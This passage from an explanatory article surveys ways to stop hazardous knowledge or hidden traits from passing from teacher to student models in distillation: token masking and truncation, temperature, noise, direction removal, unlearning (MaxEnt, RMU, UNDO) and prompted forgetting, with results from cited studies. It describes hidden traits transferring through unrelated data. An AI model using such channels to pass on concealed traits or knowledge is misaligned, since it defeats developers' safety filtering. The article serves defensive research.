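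In the masked experiment described earlier, where a student learned an arbitrary function from its teacher's top 32 tokens, the student and teacher also started from identical weights. Masking may therefore work better for a student trained from scratch, but results from one pair of model sizes and a preference for bears are weak evidence for that. Nobody appears to have masked the tokens of a withheld fact and then tested whether an unrelated student learned it.

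Without masking, the models didn't need to be closely related. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from the Pythia and OLMo families and pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In separate tests with sampled number sequences, preferences for other animals, such as dogs and cats, also passed between models with different starting weights and training data order, but the effect was usually small. Among the runs that beat every control, the median gain was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 points when teacher and student were the same model.

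Using fewer distinct samples also did little to reduce transfer. A few hundred, each repeated many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 samples.

### Keeping only the top few tokens

Many developers already discard all but the teacher's most probable tokens to save storage, and this removes the long tail of faint probabilities. But a hazardous token may be among those that remain, and truncation then makes it more prominent. The student's best response to a truncated loss is to give each kept token

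P_i / (sum of the kept probabilities)

and every other token zero. In the table, keeping the top two raises "fennel" from 30% to 37.5%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo found that keeping fewer tokens could increase transfer. They varied the number kept at each position from one to all 50,304. The preference for bears passed to the student at every setting they could measure, and most strongly when they kept between 5 and 30 tokens. This is likely because the formula above inflates "bear" wherever that word is among the kept tokens.

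Keeping more tokens makes it more likely that a given word is included. In the pair with the larger student, the top 1,000 tokens accounted for 98% of the teacher's probability. They included "bear" at 28% of positions in text that never mentioned bears.

At the other extreme, a single token per position is close to ordinary text, but it makes a poor training target. Tang, Anand and Paulo measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In the same pair, distillation raised the student's perplexity to 1.73 times its original level with all tokens and 3.13 times with one token. The control students deteriorated similarly, so truncation caused the damage rather than anything related to bears.

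### Temperature and noise

Changing the temperature doesn't delete any tokens. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so the tokens stay in the same order and anyone who knows T can reverse the change. At T = 2, "fennel" in the table is still the second most probable token. A very low temperature would hide it, but as described earlier, the student would then receive little more than a plain label.

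Random noise can blur the probabilities, but a student trained on many similar positions can average it out. In the table, the logit of "fennel" is 1.79 higher than that of "oak". If the developer adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 to every logit, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 × √2, or about 2.5, so the student can learn little from one position. Averaging over 100 similar positions reduces the standard error to 0.25, about a seventh of the difference. To hide the difference again, the developer would have to make the noise ten times stronger, which would also obscure most of the grammar and general knowledge in the teacher's logits.

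Calibrated noise is scaled to how much there is to hide. The standard form, differential privacy, limits how far any single training document can change a model's output. It suits a private record that appears once. For a method described in a thousand documents, the same guarantee would take about a thousand times as much noise. A developer could add noise only to the listed tokens, but the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities would give the same hints as after masking.

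Adding noise to the models' weights can strengthen the transfer of hidden traits. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student and measured how strongly a hidden trait passed through unrelated data. Transfer rose by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They didn't add noise to the teacher's probabilities, so their results don't rule out that approach, but they are a reason to test any use of noise before relying on it.

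Other methods alter the logits deliberately. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies them by a matrix trained to reduce

I(X; Z | Y)

This is the information that the logits Z give about the context X beyond what the correct next token Y gives. The method is meant to stop competitors from copying a model, so it is designed to disrupt all distillation. If it succeeded completely, the logits would identify only the correct token, and the student would learn no more from them than from the text.

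A developer can also restrict how much training changes the student. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies fine-tuning with a KL penalty, which keeps the student's probabilities close to those it started with. This requires a student that already works well and lacks the hazardous knowledge, so it doesn't suit one trained from scratch. The penalty also limits wanted changes.

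### Removing directions from hidden states

In hidden-state distillation there are no tokens to mask, but a developer can remove a direction from the teacher's vectors. If v is a vector of length one that points along the unwanted direction, the cleaned hidden state is

h' = h − (v · h) v

In the two-number example, the teacher's last hidden state is about (2.81, 2.31). Removing the direction (0, 1) leaves (2.81, 0), and the logits of "fennel" and "dill" both fall to zero, equal to the logit of "grass". This removes the hint that survived masking, along with whatever else the teacher represents along that direction, including harmless facts about dill.

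*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* gives the best evidence that a single direction in a teacher's activations can determine whether students acquire a trait. The researchers prompted a teacher to have a trait, such as a favourite animal, and had it write data unrelated to that trait. When they removed one direction from the teacher's activations as it wrote, students trained on the data acquired almost none of the trait. When they replaced the prompt with the added direction, students acquired the trait again.

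In that experiment, the students trained on text and the trait came from a prompt. Hazardous knowledge consists of many facts and skills, which probably don't share one direction. A developer might have to remove hundreds of directions, and each removal would reduce general ability somewhat. The formula also removes only information that is encoded linearly, so a student could still learn a fact that the teacher represents through a more complicated combination of its activations. A developer who trains the student to match several of the teacher's layers would have to clean each of them.

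Another option is to have the student match fewer numbers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* analyses students that start from the teacher's initial weights and copy extra outputs unrelated to the teacher's task. Each update reaches the student through a matrix whose rank is at most the number of copied outputs, so a student that copies 100 numbers can be corrected in at most 100 independent directions at a time. In experiments on handwritten digits, copying fewer outputs also limited what passed to the student. But the limit applies to both wanted and unwanted knowledge unless the developer knows which directions carry which.

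None of these experiments trained a student on cleaned hidden states and then tested it for the knowledge the cleaning was meant to remove. Such a test should include relearning, because matching hidden states may pass on material that doesn't affect the student's answers.

### Unlearning in the teacher

All these methods try to filter out the knowledge as it leaves the teacher. Lee and colleagues instead used unlearning to remove it from the teacher's outputs before distilling the teacher into a student with random starting weights.

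In their first experiment, two students learned to match the outputs of a model that had never had an unwanted capability. One student started with the capability, and the other started with random weights. After training, the two behaved almost identically, but the first relearned the capability quickly, while the second relearned it about as slowly as the model that had never had it. The difference therefore came from what was already in the first student's weights before training.

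In practice a developer doesn't have a perfect teacher to copy, so the next experiment used ordinary unlearning. For the language test, Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the unwanted capability. For the arithmetic test, a model with 300 million parameters learned all four operations, and multiplication and division were unwanted. They compared three unlearning methods:

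| Method | What training does on the unwanted material |
|---|---|
| GradDiff | Makes the model worse at predicting it |
| MaxEnt | Pushes the model's probabilities towards being equal for all tokens |
| RMU | Pushes the model's hidden states in a random direction |

Each method also had a second loss term to protect the wanted capability. With MaxEnt, the model's loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 12.4, about what it would get by giving every token the same probability. Its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

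The researchers then trained a fresh student of the same size to match the unlearned teacher's probabilities, using forward KL. They didn't filter the student's text, which included Korean documents and multiplication problems. On those documents and problems, the student learned from teacher predictions that were now nearly useless.

To measure how much unwanted knowledge was left, they fine-tuned each model on the unwanted material for 500 steps at ten learning rates and reported the fastest recovery. The unlearned teachers recovered the knowledge quickly, but their students took much longer, in some cases almost as long as a model trained from scratch on filtered data.

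RMU gave the weakest result in the arithmetic tests. Before unlearning, the model solved about 87% of addition and subtraction problems and about 87% of multiplication and division problems. After MaxEnt, it solved 80% of the former and only 1.3% of the latter. After RMU, the figures were 62% and 6.8%. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning better than its teacher, but less well than the other students. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student's results can depend on how cleanly its teacher has separated what to keep from what to forget.

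So a capability that remained in the teacher's weights but no longer showed in its outputs mostly didn't reach the student. This fits how logit distillation works, since a student that starts with random weights gets only outputs from the teacher. However, the unlearning must change the teacher's predictions on every kind of text that the student will train on. Refusal training, as discussed earlier, probably doesn't do that. Some unlearning methods also leave traces in a model's probabilities, as the experiment with invented birth years and postcodes showed, and a student could learn from those traces.

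The experiments used small models and broad capabilities. A developer can suppress Korean without harming English because the two share little vocabulary, but dangerous virology overlaps heavily with ordinary virology. The experiments also did not test whether suppression keeps isolated facts from reaching the student as reliably as it does a language.

This approach has a practical advantage over filtering the teacher's training data, because the unlearning methods needed labels for less than 0.01% of that data. The developer can also apply unlearning to a copy of the teacher and keep the original for other uses, so damage to the copy matters only if it reaches the student.

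### Erasing part of the weights

Training a fresh student from scratch is expensive. For developers who want to clean an existing model instead, Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper variant called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the damaged copy by distillation from the undamaged one. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

where N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old model to erase. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 with β = 1 the student starts from scratch.

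More damage made the model more resistant to relearning, but the repair took longer. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, the model treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the compute. That figure is based on training steps and excludes the computation the teacher needs to score the text.

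The researchers also tried UNDO on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions with Gemma 2 2B, a model of about two billion parameters. They set α to 0.25 and β to zero, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. For both subjects, and with both MaxEnt and RMU, the repaired models relearned the hazardous material more slowly across a range of fine-tuning attacks than models that had only been through unlearning.

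Gaining this resistance lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by an average of 4.88 percentage points. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. Stronger damage lowered scores much further. In a separate comparison, the original model scored 55%, while the repaired model scored 49% at α = 0.25, 37% at 0.35 and 25% at 0.6, which is no better than guessing.

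Lee and colleagues attribute this result to insufficient repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of Gemma 2 2B's original training text, whereas the language and arithmetic models at α = 0.6 needed roughly 35% and 20% of theirs. A company with the original data and enough computing power might do better. The WMDP test also started from a model that had the knowledge, so it doesn't show how a fresh student of an unlearned teacher would score.

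### Telling the teacher to forget

Prompting a teacher is a much easier way to change its outputs. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) told the teacher in a prompt that it had unlearned the Harry Potter books and should respond as if it had never known them. The student, which was the same model without the prompt, learned to match the teacher's raw logits for its most probable tokens, both on questions about the books and on unrelated questions, where the prompt should make little difference.

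DUET needs little data. Zhong and colleagues used 100 questions about Harry Potter and 200 for each of two WMDP subjects, without any answers. Before training, the student's most probable first tokens included correct answers, and afterwards they were words such as "None" and "Unfortunately". They report that DUET matched or beat earlier methods at forgetting and did negligible harm to other abilities.

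But the student started with the knowledge in its weights. In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, a model that also started with the knowledge relearned it quickly, even after learning to match a perfect teacher's outputs. Zhong and colleagues report that their student resists prompts designed to bring the knowledge back, but resisting prompts is easier than resisting fine-tuning.

A developer could instead train a fresh student from the prompted teacher, placing the instruction before every document the teacher scores. This would not require changing the teacher's weights. It might fail on documents that contain part of the fact, because a teacher told that an answer is unknown tends to complete a partial answer anyway. The instruction must also describe the hazard well enough for the teacher to recognise it in a sentence about rainwater.

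### Filtering part of the teacher's data

Filtering the teacher's training data can help even if the filter misses a lot. Tang, Anand and Paulo deleted the sentences about bears from 50%, 75%, 87.5% or all of the documents used to fine-tune their teacher. The student's preference for bears fell steadily as they deleted more of these sentences, and almost vanished when they deleted them all. The teacher's preference changed little until fewer than a quarter of the documents still mentioned bears.

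Testing only the teacher would have missed most of this improvement, and it can mislead in other ways. When the sentences about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher's preference for bears was about as strong, but its students acquired much less of it. First-person documents gave the teacher a stronger preference than third-person ones, but less of it passed to the student. To find out whether a cleaned teacher is safe to distil from, a developer therefore has to train and test a student.
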